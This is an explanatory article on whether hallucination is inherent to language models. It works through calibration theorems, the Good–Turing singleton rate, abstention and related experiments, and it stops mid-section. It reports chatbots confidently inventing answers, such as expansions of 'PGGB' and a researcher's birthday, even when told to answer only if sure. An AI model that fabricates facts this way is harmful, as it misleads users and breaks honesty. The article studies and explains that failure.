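# Is Hallucination Inherent to Neural Networks Trained on Finite Data?

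## What is claimed when hallucination is called inherent?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know" or asked for context.

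A correct answer was in print at the time. PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software for comparing many genomes without treating one as the reference. Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Building pangenome graphs*. *A pangenome graph reference of 30 chicken genomes* (November 2023) also gives the full name.

People disagree about whether hallucinations are inherent to language models, and part of the disagreement is about the word "inherent". In *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, Illinois Tech's librarians call hallucinations inevitable and cite Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Yet that paper has a paragraph headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". The technology news site The Decoder interpreted the paper similarly to the librarians in *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. OpenAI, where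 three of the paper's four authors worked, lists inevitability as a misconception in its own summary, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). It says hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

### Base models, post-training and abstention

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they collect a very large body of text and adjust the numerical parameters of a neural network so that it gives high probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in view of the tokens before it. The result is a base model. Multiplying the successive predictions gives the probability of a whole text:

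p̂(w₁…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) · p̂(w₂ | w₁) · … · p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the texts x in the training data, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. If those texts are sampled from a distribution p, the aim is to bring p̂ close to p.

The training sample is huge but finite. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all its training data, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. That is plenty for learning spelling or grammar, because the same patterns recur everywhere. It does not help with an arbitrary fact, which no one can infer from patterns in other data. OpenAI compares this to sorting photographs of pets, where an algorithm can learn to separate cats from dogs but no algorithm can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture. A base model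 that receives the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" will still continue with a date, because dates follow such words in ordinary text.

False statements in the training text add to the errors, because a base model can reproduce them. Theorists mostly assume error-free data. This strengthens their lower bounds on error, because a model that must err even when trained only on true statements is unlikely to do better with false ones mixed in. Under the same assumption, a perfect fit, p̂ = p, would produce no falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues note that reaching it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

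Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of instructions with good responses, then optimise it on human feedback, and more recently add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Post-training uses much less data than pretraining (45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than a hundredth of the pretraining figure), but it changes the training objective. A post-trained model no longer has to imitate its source text, so a theorem about base models need not apply to it.

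Post-training can teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly, whether it is "I don't know" or a partial answer that points out what is missing. In their example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The right response is to ask for the weight.

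A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 99% of the questions, getting 24% of all questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 48%, getting 22% right and 26% wrong. Comparing two different models does not isolate the effect of abstaining, but the newer model made about a third as many errors, and its share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower. A report of any error rate therefore also has to give the answer rate, which is the share of questions the system answers.

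### Two kinds of calibration

The best-known theorem on this subject depends heavily on the word "calibrated", which has two easily confused meanings that both go back to weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

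Confidence calibration applies the idea to answers. If a system is calibrated in this sense, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Generative calibration concerns the probabilities with which a model produces text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define it over pieces of information rather than exact wordings, since one can phrase the same fact in many ways. A model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with probability about z occur, on average, with frequency z in the source of its training data.

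Generative calibration and confidence calibration can differ widely, as the example of one person's birthday shows. Suppose the source always gives the person's true birthday, but the training sample doesn't include it. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each of the 365 dates 1/365. In the source, one of those dates has frequency 1 and the other 364 have frequency 0, which averages to 1/365. The model therefore has perfect generative calibration, yet when it generates a date, that date is false 364 times out of 365. Confidence calibration requires only that the system attach a confidence of 1/365 to whichever date it names, and a system could use that low confidence as a reason to withhold the date. But it would then lose generative calibration, because it would put its probability on "I don't know" where the source has a birthday.

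So "calibrated" can describe a model that fabricates or one that has what it needs to stop fabricating. Pretraining pushes towards generative calibration, but chatbot users want something closer to confidence calibration.

### Why a question may be unanswerable

A question is unanswerable for a model if the model can get it right only by luck. This can happen for three reasons.

Some questions have no answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses cases that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero or inverting a singular matrix. Questions that rest on a false assumption also have no answer, and neither does the question about the dog until its owner supplies the weight. No amount of training data would supply an answer, though a model could in principle learn to recognise many such questions from their form.

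In other cases the answer exists but was not in the training data. Unlisted birthdays are the standard example, and recent events are another. Barolo (2026) notes in *From Tokens To Agents* that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with training data that stopped at 30 September 2024. More data or a web search can make some of these questions answerable.

The remaining possibility is that the answer was in the training data and the model did not retain it. How much a model retains depends partly on its size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a family of open-weight models, reports that the larger version does significantly better on knowledge tests than the smaller one, as its developers had expected, because more parameters allow a model to retain more of its pretraining data.

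"Not retained" can mean that a model did not store a fact, or that it stored the fact but cannot recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the rest. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction (for example, from the club to the band that played its first gig there, instead of from the band to the club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall 25 to 33%, but reasoning first recovered a good part of the loss. The recall test is strict, since a model had to pass all four questions. Developers also probably favour Wikipedia in training,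 so the storage figures would presumably be lower for a source such as a town council's minutes. Even so, a wrong answer from a large model is weak evidence that the fact is missing from its parameters.

Whether an answer exists depends only on the question. The other two reasons also depend on the model, and test designers often overlook them. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing tests sort unanswerable questions into the same types whichever model is being tested. The PGGB question has an answer, so for those chatbots it was either missing from the data or not retained. The chicken-genome paper appeared ten months before GPT-5's cutoff date, so the name may have been in the model's training data. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI does not publish that data.

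### Four meanings of "inherent"

Someone who calls hallucination inherent may be making any of these claims:

1. For every model, some input somewhere produces an error.
2. A calibrated base model errs at a positive rate.
3. Any learner that is useful errs at a positive rate.
4. Deployed systems cannot avoid hallucinating.

The claim that some input produces an error is easy to establish for ordinary language models. Kalai and Vempala observe that any model which gives every string a positive probability, as language models commonly do, will hallucinate with positive probability. They add that hallucinations will be rare if this probability is small, so the rate is the quantity to study. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues more ambitiously, from the theory of computation, that no model with finitely many parameters can approximate all computable functions,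 so there will always be inputs on which it departs from the target, and hallucination is therefore a structural limitation rather than a bug. That conclusion does not follow in any sense that matters to users, because the premise holds even if the model departs from the target only on inputs that nobody will ever type, or only by answering "I don't know", which would not mislead anyone.

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must hallucinate at roughly the rate at which its source yields arbitrary facts absent from the training data. This result would hold for any method of fitting a distribution to text, not only for neural networks. The theorem does not force any errors if the model is not calibrated, which is why Kalai and Vempala warn against taking it to mean that hallucination is inevitable. It also forces none if the training data is missing no facts, and *Innovation*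 (2026) notes that this leaves open whether a sufficiently large corpus could eliminate the problem.

People who say that deployed systems cannot avoid hallucination often rely on arguments about the base model. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which offers banks a framework for managing the risk, argues that language models predict plausible sequences instead of verifying them, and that the world changes after the training data end. Both observations are correct, but neither rules out a deployed system that abstains whenever its data are insufficient, because such a system adds post-training to the base model, and often a search engine, a calculator or an output filter. OpenAI's reply, that models can abstain when uncertain, assumes that the system's uncertainty is high on the questions it would get wrong, which is an empirical question. Developers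 also may not reward abstention, since most benchmarks score it as a wrong answer.

### A system that never errs

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to any unqualified claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their system combines a database of questions with verified answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates on any input. Because such a system could be deployed, the claim about deployed systems is false if taken literally. The claim that every model errs on some input is also false, provided that abstaining does not count as an error. The theorem about calibrated base models still holds, because this system is not designed to match the distribution of natural text.

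The database was not trained on a sample, but a similar program can learn from finite data. It stores every question and answer in an error-free training set, returns the stored answer when it is asked one of those questions again, and abstains otherwise. As long as the facts do not change, this learner makes no mistakes either, whatever the size of its sample. Kalai and colleagues mention two more models of this type, one that always outputs "I don't know" and one that recites training texts at random.

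Hardly anyone would want to use any of these systems. The database cannot answer a question that its makers did not foresee, and the reciter never produces a new sentence. Anyone who seriously claims that hallucination is inherent must therefore specify what a model has to do besides avoid falsehood, and there are several reasonable options. One could require a minimum answer rate on the questions people actually ask, or one could require breadth, meaning that the model can produce the full range of valid statements and not just a small, safe subset. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid statements or give up some of that range. One could also limit the learner's memory, as *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*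 (2026) does, and then errors can arise even about facts that were in the data.

A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A medical reference tool that answers only half of its users' questions, but is always right, lacks full breadth, yet many hospitals would be glad to have it. Whether anyone can build such a tool from a finite sample depends on whether a learner can tell which questions it can answer.

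## Why must a calibrated model invent facts that its data barely cover?

A calibrated base model matches the frequencies of the source its training data came from, but a finite sample never contains everything the source can produce. How often the model has to make something up depends on how much is missing, which can be estimated well from the sample itself.

### Estimating what a sample lacks

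Suppose we draw 1,000 statements at random from a source of true statements about people's birthdays. A hundred famous people appear eight times each, making up 800 of the statements, and 200 obscure people appear once each, making up the other 200. How likely is the next statement to be about someone new?

The collector can set aside each statement in turn and check whether it appears among the other 999. The statements about famous people always do, but the 200 about obscure people don't, so each of those 200 would have been new to someone who had only the other 999. Since 200 of the 1,000 draws were new in this sense, about 20% of the next draws should be new as well.

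The probability that the next draw is new is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of items seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park while working on German ciphers. It can be computed without knowing how many birthdays there are or how unevenly the source mentions them. Kalai and Vempala use a guarantee that the estimate is within 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) of the true missing mass with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of draws. At 95% confidence, that margin is 20 percentage points for 1,000 draws, which is too wide to be useful, but only 0.6 points for a million. Typical errors are much smaller than the guarantee.

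Applied to training data, the estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of singletons divided by the number of statements, not the number of people. In the example, 200 of the 300 people are singletons, or two thirds, but the singleton rate is 20%. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one expects base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The first 20% has to be the share of birthday statements that are the only one about that person's birthday.

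### The assumed world and the bound

Kalai and Vempala presented their theorem in 2024 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Their deliberately simple setting has a large, finite set of plausible statements of some arbitrary kind, such as what a given person ate for lunch on a given day, and where. Which statements are true, and how often the source mentions each one, is random. This gives a distribution p that is positive on the facts, F, and zero on all other statements, H. A corpus consists of n documents drawn independently from the source, each with at most one such statement. Any learning algorithm may turn the corpus into a model, which is a distribution g over statements. The model generates statements without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is g(H), the probability that a generated statement is false.

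Two assumptions do most of the work:

- Facts are sparse. For every lunch that someone ate there are a great many plausible lunches that nobody ate. Formally, |F| ≤ e^(−s)|H| for some large s.
- Unobserved statements are all alike. Given the corpus, each has the same chance of being true and the same expected frequency in the source, so nothing in the data hints at which ones are true.

Statements that follow from a rule, such as 17 < 252395, are outside the set, and the theorem forces no errors about them.

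The formal definition of calibration starts by dividing the statements into groups and replacing each statement's frequency with the average for its group. If Π is the division and B is the group containing statement y, the averaged distribution is

p^Π(y) = p(B) / |B|

A model g is calibrated if g = p^Π for some division Π of the statements into groups. If each statement has its own group, then g = p and the model never errs. If all statements share one group, the model picks statements uniformly at random and is almost always wrong. Both models are calibrated, so calibration alone does not determine the hallucination rate, and the theorem also depends on the corpus being finite.

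To measure miscalibration, one groups the statements by the probability the model gives them and compares the model's total for each group with the source's:

Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)|, summed over the groups B

This is 0 for a calibrated model and never more than 1. (The theorem itself allows coarser groups, with similar rather than identical probabilities.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

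g(H) ≥ singleton rate − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Suppose the corpus has a million statements about lunch and a singleton rate of 20%, and there are a million possible false statements about lunch for each true one. At 99% confidence, the last two terms total less than 0.7 percentage points, so a calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its statements about lunch. With a miscalibration of 0.05, the minimum falls to 14.3%.

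This version of the bound gives no guarantee for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the sparsity term 0.82 at 99% confidence. A later version by Kalai and colleagues, which also covers prompts and abstention, replaces that term with 2/364 but has a larger term for sample size.

### Why the bound holds

If the singleton rate is 20%, the source assigns about 20% of its probability to facts missing from the corpus. The proof shows that a calibrated model must assign nearly as much probability to statements missing from the corpus, and that nearly all of those statements are false.

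A calibrated model gives each group of statements the same total probability as the source does. This includes groups that contain only unobserved statements. If a group mixes observed and unobserved statements, the averaging shifts some probability from missing facts to observed ones. This shift is small because no algorithm can distinguish the missing facts from other unobserved statements, and unobserved statements far outnumber observed ones. The expected shift is at most |O|/|U|, where O is the set of observed statements and U the set of unobserved ones. In the lunch example, this is about one in a million.

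So the model generates a new statement about 20% of the time. Each new statement has the same chance of being true, at most |F|/|U|, which is again about one in a million, so it makes no difference which unobserved statements the model prefers. Almost all of that 20% is therefore false. These figures are averages, and turning them into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ divides the sparsity term by δ.

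Miscalibration can let a model avoid these errors, because a model with miscalibration m can put up to m less probability on unobserved statements than the source does. A model that only recites training texts puts no probability on them, so its miscalibration is at least 20% and the bound no longer requires any errors. But the bound is only a minimum, and a miscalibrated model can also put too much probability on unobserved statements and hallucinate more.

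In general, the lower bound on the hallucination rate can't be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that spreads a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over the unobserved statements, and the rest evenly over the observed ones. It would make a poor language model, but it is nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about lunches are singletons, in which case a calibrated model would get about half of its lunches wrong. But few references to published articles should appear only once, because authors list their papers on CVs and institutional pages, and several indexes repeat them. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why chatbots notoriously invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

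### Whether real base models are calibrated

It is hard to check whether base models satisfy the theorem's main condition, because this requires adding up a model's probability over every wording of a statement and knowing how often the source makes that statement. A low training loss does not show that the condition holds. Kalai and Vempala construct a model that outputs "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates in less than 1% of its outputs, yet its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or under seven bits per document, which is very little for a long text.

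Pretraining would not stop at such a model, because moving probability from "yay" to real text lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues generalize this argument. They multiply the probability of every text that the model rates above some threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. At s = 1, the size of the loss's slope equals the gap between the model's total probability on those texts and the source's total. If there is a gap, some other value of s gives a lower loss, so a model flexible enough to learn this simple correction should end up with a small gap. This establishes calibration at only one threshold, which is weaker than the definition above but enough for their later version of the bound.

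Measurements of calibration in language models are mixed. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, this confidence matched their accuracy well. However, this is confidence calibration on questions, while the theorem concerns generative calibration. An earlier study of free text, *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), found that neural language models gave too little probability to genuine sequences, especially rare ones, and too much to ill-formed ones. The models were therefore miscalibrated in the region where singletons lie, but not in a useful way, because the probability did not go to well-attested text.

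### Testing the relationship

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* ("monofact" is another word for a singleton), Miao and Kearns (2025) built data sources in which they controlled how frequently facts appeared. They took film facts from the database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each fact a random number of times and sampled 10,000 statements from the copies. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. By changing the distribution's shape, they could produce samples with hardly any singletons or samples made up almost entirely of them.

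They trained a bigram model on each sample, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. Such a model hallucinates by splicing, because after a co-star it may continue with any of that co-star's films, including films the first actor never appeared in.

The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of singletons in the sample, from about 0 when there were none to about 50% when there was nothing else. Under the theorem, a rate as low as 50% at that end requires a badly miscalibrated model, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of singletons, because changing the shape of the Pareto distribution presumably also changes how many different facts a sample contains, and more facts can be spliced in more ways.

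In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns held the data fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the model. They upweighted some of the training statements by adding one extra count for each pair of neighbouring items in them. Upweighting 312 of 5,000 statements, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, with the largest effects where singletons were common. The model had become overconfident about the chosen statements, so it drew less often from the uncertain remainder. When they upweighted every statement, the effect disappeared because all the counts rose together.

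The results were less uniform with transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small models on invented biographies. For T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on prompted recall stayed about level, whereas it kept improving without the repetition. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. GPT-2 generates text in the same way as today's chatbots, so the 8 to 10% reduction is probably the better guide to them. The increase under late repetition also shows that the hallucination rate depends on where the probability goes as well as on the amount of miscalibration.

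### Giving up calibration

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava examine whether a model could avoid hallucination altogether by abandoning calibration, since a little miscalibration can reduce it. They keep the assumptions that facts are sparse and that unobserved statements are equally likely to be true. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they call the total probability it gives those statements its innovation rate, g(U).

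A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data are all true and a false statement has to come from outside them. The converse almost holds too. Take any unobserved statement that the model can generate. If the world contains at most K facts, that statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, and if it is not true, the model hallucinates. Calibration plays no part in this argument. For the rate, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

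g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K/(δ|U|))

If at most one unobserved statement in a million can be true, then at 99% confidence at least 99.99% of what the model generates outside its training data is false. Giving up calibration therefore reduces hallucination only to the extent that the model generates fewer new statements. Upweighting is consistent with this, since it moves probability back towards statements from the training set.

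*Innovation* argues that a model that gives unobserved statements some probability will almost certainly hallucinate at a nonzero rate, however it divides that probability among them. If no single unobserved statement gets more than 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, the true ones, which number at most K, get at most K/(K + 1) of it, and the rest goes to false statements. If one statement gets more than 1/(K + 1), it is almost certainly false. Either way, the hallucination rate is at least g(U)/(K + 1), with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. This bound is tiny for a realistic number of facts, so it is useful for ruling out a rate of zero but not for predicting how often a model will err.

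More training data would not change the odds that a new statement is true, as long as true statements remain rare among the unobserved ones. The size of the corpus does not appear in the bounds based on innovation. When Kalai and Vempala drop the assumption that unobserved statements have equal expected frequencies, however, their error term grows with the corpus, and for a large enough corpus their bound guarantees nothing.

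More data still helps. A larger corpus leaves less missing mass, so a calibrated model trained on it will innovate less. How much less depends on the source. Kalai and Vempala note that in many power-law distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once even as the dataset grows. The minutes of public meetings, for example, contain many details that nobody repeats.

Das and Srivastava's experiments add little. On invented biographies without structure, the innovation rate of their n-gram models (generalised bigram models) equalled the hallucination rate, as they say one might have expected. They also trained such models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each output could be a review. The share of rejected outputs closely tracked the innovation rate, but the judges did not assess whether the outputs were true.

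### How far the assumptions reach

In this framework, a fact is any statement the source can produce, true or not. *Innovation* gives the example of a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia. Every statement in Wikipedia counts as a fact, and any other statement is a hallucination. The model would therefore be hallucinating if it gave a correct birthday that Wikipedia never mentions, but not if it repeated a wrong one that Wikipedia prints. For arbitrary facts in a reliable source, the difference between this definition and the truth is small. It matters much more for a model that draws correct conclusions nobody has written down, which is why the theorem leaves out statements that follow from rules.

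The Good–Turing estimate also needs independent draws, and real corpora are not independent samples, partly because developers remove duplicate documents. If the collector in the birthday example threw out all repeats, the 300 remaining statements would all be singletons, and the estimate would jump from 20% to 100% although the source had not changed. The distortion is less extreme in practice because differently worded documents that repeat the same fact remain in the corpus, but counting singletons in a cleaned corpus still does not give a hallucination rate.

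The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is more doubtful. Even birthdays break it slightly, because once the corpus contains Ann's birthday, any statement giving her one of the other 364 dates is false. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version of their result in which some unseen statements can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, which multiplies the sparsity term by r. If the corpus covers half of a population whose members are otherwise alike, r is about 2, so the result changes little.

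In science the clues are much stronger. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumption a new statement would almost never be true, so discovery would be practically impossible for any algorithm. They instead assume a frontier of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the data. The expected ratio of true to false statements among the frontier statements a model generates then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per falsehood on average.

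Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to name a material from its chemical elements, its properties and a partial description of its structure. They defined a singleton as a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. On materials held out from the same database, a higher share of singletons led to both more correct new formulas and more hallucinated ones. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the exact material on record, so some of the supposed errors may have been workable alternatives. Clues such as a material's elements and properties improve a model's guesses, but some guesses will still be wrong when the clues don't fully determine the answer.

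Finally, the theorem applies to statements that the model generates without a prompt. A prompt can raise or lower the hallucination rate. If it contains the relevant facts, the model does not have to supply them. If it begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", an example from Kalai and Vempala, there may be no factual way to continue. The 20% in the birthday example is an average over unprompted statements, which mention famous people far more often than obscure ones. If the same model is asked only about people missing from its corpus, it will be wrong nearly every time it gives a date.

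## Does allowing "I don't know" remove the errors?

A model asked for a birthday missing from its corpus could reply "I don't know" instead of giving a date. The 2024 theorem includes neither prompts nor this reply. Kalai and colleagues added both, first in a preprint in September 2025 and then in *Nature* in April 2026. In May 2025 they also asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to give a date only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

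DeepSeek-V3's post-training may have caused those answers. The new theorem applies to models before post-training. It implies that a calibrated base model would guess even if its training text were free of errors and included many honest "I don't know"s.

### From generating to classifying

The theorem compares generating a text with judging whether a given text is valid. Suppose the plausible texts divide into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and the source p produces only valid ones. In the Is-It-Valid test, a fair coin decides whether the test-taker sees a text drawn from p or an error drawn uniformly from E. The test-taker has to say whether the text is valid, and blind guessing is wrong half the time.

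Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. One accepts a text x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, and err the probability that the model generates an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that every model satisfies

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

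Here δ measures miscalibration (in the 2024 bound the same letter stood for the chance that the guarantee fails). If T is the set of texts above the threshold, then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

In the earlier example, a birthday is missing from the data and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, which makes err_iiv one half. Since no date is above the threshold, the model and the source both put zero probability there, and δ is 0. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 363/364, and its actual error rate is 364/365.

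For spelling, err_iiv is close to zero. "Greetings" appears so often in the training data that a base model gives "Greatings" a far lower probability, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model must make errors. The bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because there is only one wrong answer and |V|/|E| is at least 1.

### The proof

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Both mistakes show up in what the model generates.

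The classifier accepts every error above the threshold. Half of the test consists of errors, all equally likely, so each one comes up with probability 1/(2|E|). The model generates each accepted error with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Summing over these errors shows that the model generates them at least twice as often as they cause mistakes on the test. This step does not need calibration.

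Below the threshold, it does. Suppose 30% of what the source produces lies there. The classifier wrongly rejects these valid texts, which make up 15% of the test. The model must also put 30% of its probability below the threshold, give or take δ. Very little of that can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, so the model's error rate is at least twice 15%, minus |V|/|E| and minus δ. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

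The version with prompts has the same proof. The threshold becomes one divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by that smallest number of errors.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

A small δ does not imply accuracy, since picking texts uniformly at random gives a δ of zero. One can estimate δ without knowing which texts are true by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's outputs above it.

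Pretraining pushes δ down by the rescaling argument given earlier. With the probabilities above the threshold scaled by a factor s, the average loss L is

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) · ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) · p̂(T))

If the source puts 70% of its probability above the threshold and the model puts only 60% there, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is −0.1, so raising s a little lowers the loss.

The gain can be tiny, though. In this example, the best s is about 1.56 and lowers the loss by roughly 0.03 bits per text. So the argument makes a large δ unlikely after long training, but it doesn't show that δ is negligible compared with a singleton rate of 10 or 20%.

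It also assumes that the model can learn the correction. Nakkiran and colleagues studied when this is plausible for the confidence calibration described earlier, which is based on a model's most common answer. They proved that a model is calibrated in this way exactly when no correction from a certain family would lower its loss. But a language model can only make such a correction by changing its next-token probabilities, starting with the first token. Before it begins to write, it therefore has to represent how likely it is to reach a given answer. That seems easy for a date but hard for an answer that follows a page of reasoning. Consistent with this, in their experiments on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models lost their reliable calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. The case for a small δ is therefore strongest for short factual answers, like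 those in the birthday example.

### Arbitrary facts and honest abstentions

Getting a number from the theorem requires knowing the lowest error rate a classifier can achieve. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for their Arbitrary Facts model, in which the answers to questions follow no pattern.

The correct answer to each prompt c is drawn at random from a set of possible answers, such as the 365 dates, independently of all other prompts. In the source, the response to c is the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" otherwise. Both responses count as valid. Each answer can be written in only one way, and training prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model gets later. Kalai and colleagues admit that this last assumption is unrealistic but expect more errors when it fails.

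A singleton is now a prompt that the training data answer exactly once, ignoring abstentions. The singleton rate sr is still their share of the N training examples. With probability at least 99%, any learning algorithm ends up with a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For birthdays it is 364. They also describe a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, again with probability at least 99%. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the two results give:

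| Training examples | Term for wrong dates | Term for sample size | Any model errs at least | The calibrated learner errs at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.0055 | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.0055 | 0.0146 | 0.180 − δ | 0.201 |

The guarantee is empty below about 330,000 examples, loose at a million, and nearly tight at a hundred million. At a hundred million, a calibrated model must get at least 18% of its responses wrong, even though it can always answer "I don't know".

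The calibrated learner still guesses because it abstains only as often as the writers of its training data did. It memorises every answer in that data. For a prompt the data never answered, it outputs "I don't know" with probability 1 − α_c and otherwise picks a date at random. Obituary writers usually have the date of birth at hand and print it, so a calibrated model gives a date just as often, even when it lacks that information.

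This is why adding abstentions to the corpus helps less than one might hope. Suppose a corpus has a million training examples, all of them answers, and 200,000 are singletons. If writers instead answered each question only half the time, a corpus of two million examples would contain the same number of answers. The singleton rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and forced errors would fall with it. But a calibrated model would now abstain half the time, even when asked for Einstein's birthday, and about a fifth of the dates it did give would still be wrong.

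Abstentions would remove more errors if they were better placed. α_c can differ between prompts, so if writers decline more often when the person is obscure, a calibrated model will too, and its abstentions will replace more wrong answers than right ones. Abstaining on exactly the questions that the sample doesn't answer would remove the errors. The writers can't arrange this, since they don't know which of their texts will end up in the sample. A developer can, but only in post-training, by checking which questions the pretrained model gets wrong and writing "I don't know" examples for those.

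No algorithm can do much better while staying calibrated. The training data contain no information about the answers to unanswered prompts, so in their proof Kalai and colleagues treat those answers as chosen at random after training, when the classifier is already fixed. If the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for some person, it rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability k/365. These two error rates average one half whatever k is, so on unanswered prompts the classifier does no better than random guessing. The main theorem converts this classification error into a lower bound on generated errors.

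### Models that represent the task badly

A model can also fail the Is-It-Valid test when its data are ample, because its design cannot capture the difference between right and wrong. If opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any model in a family G can reach, the theorem gives

err ≥ 2 · opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

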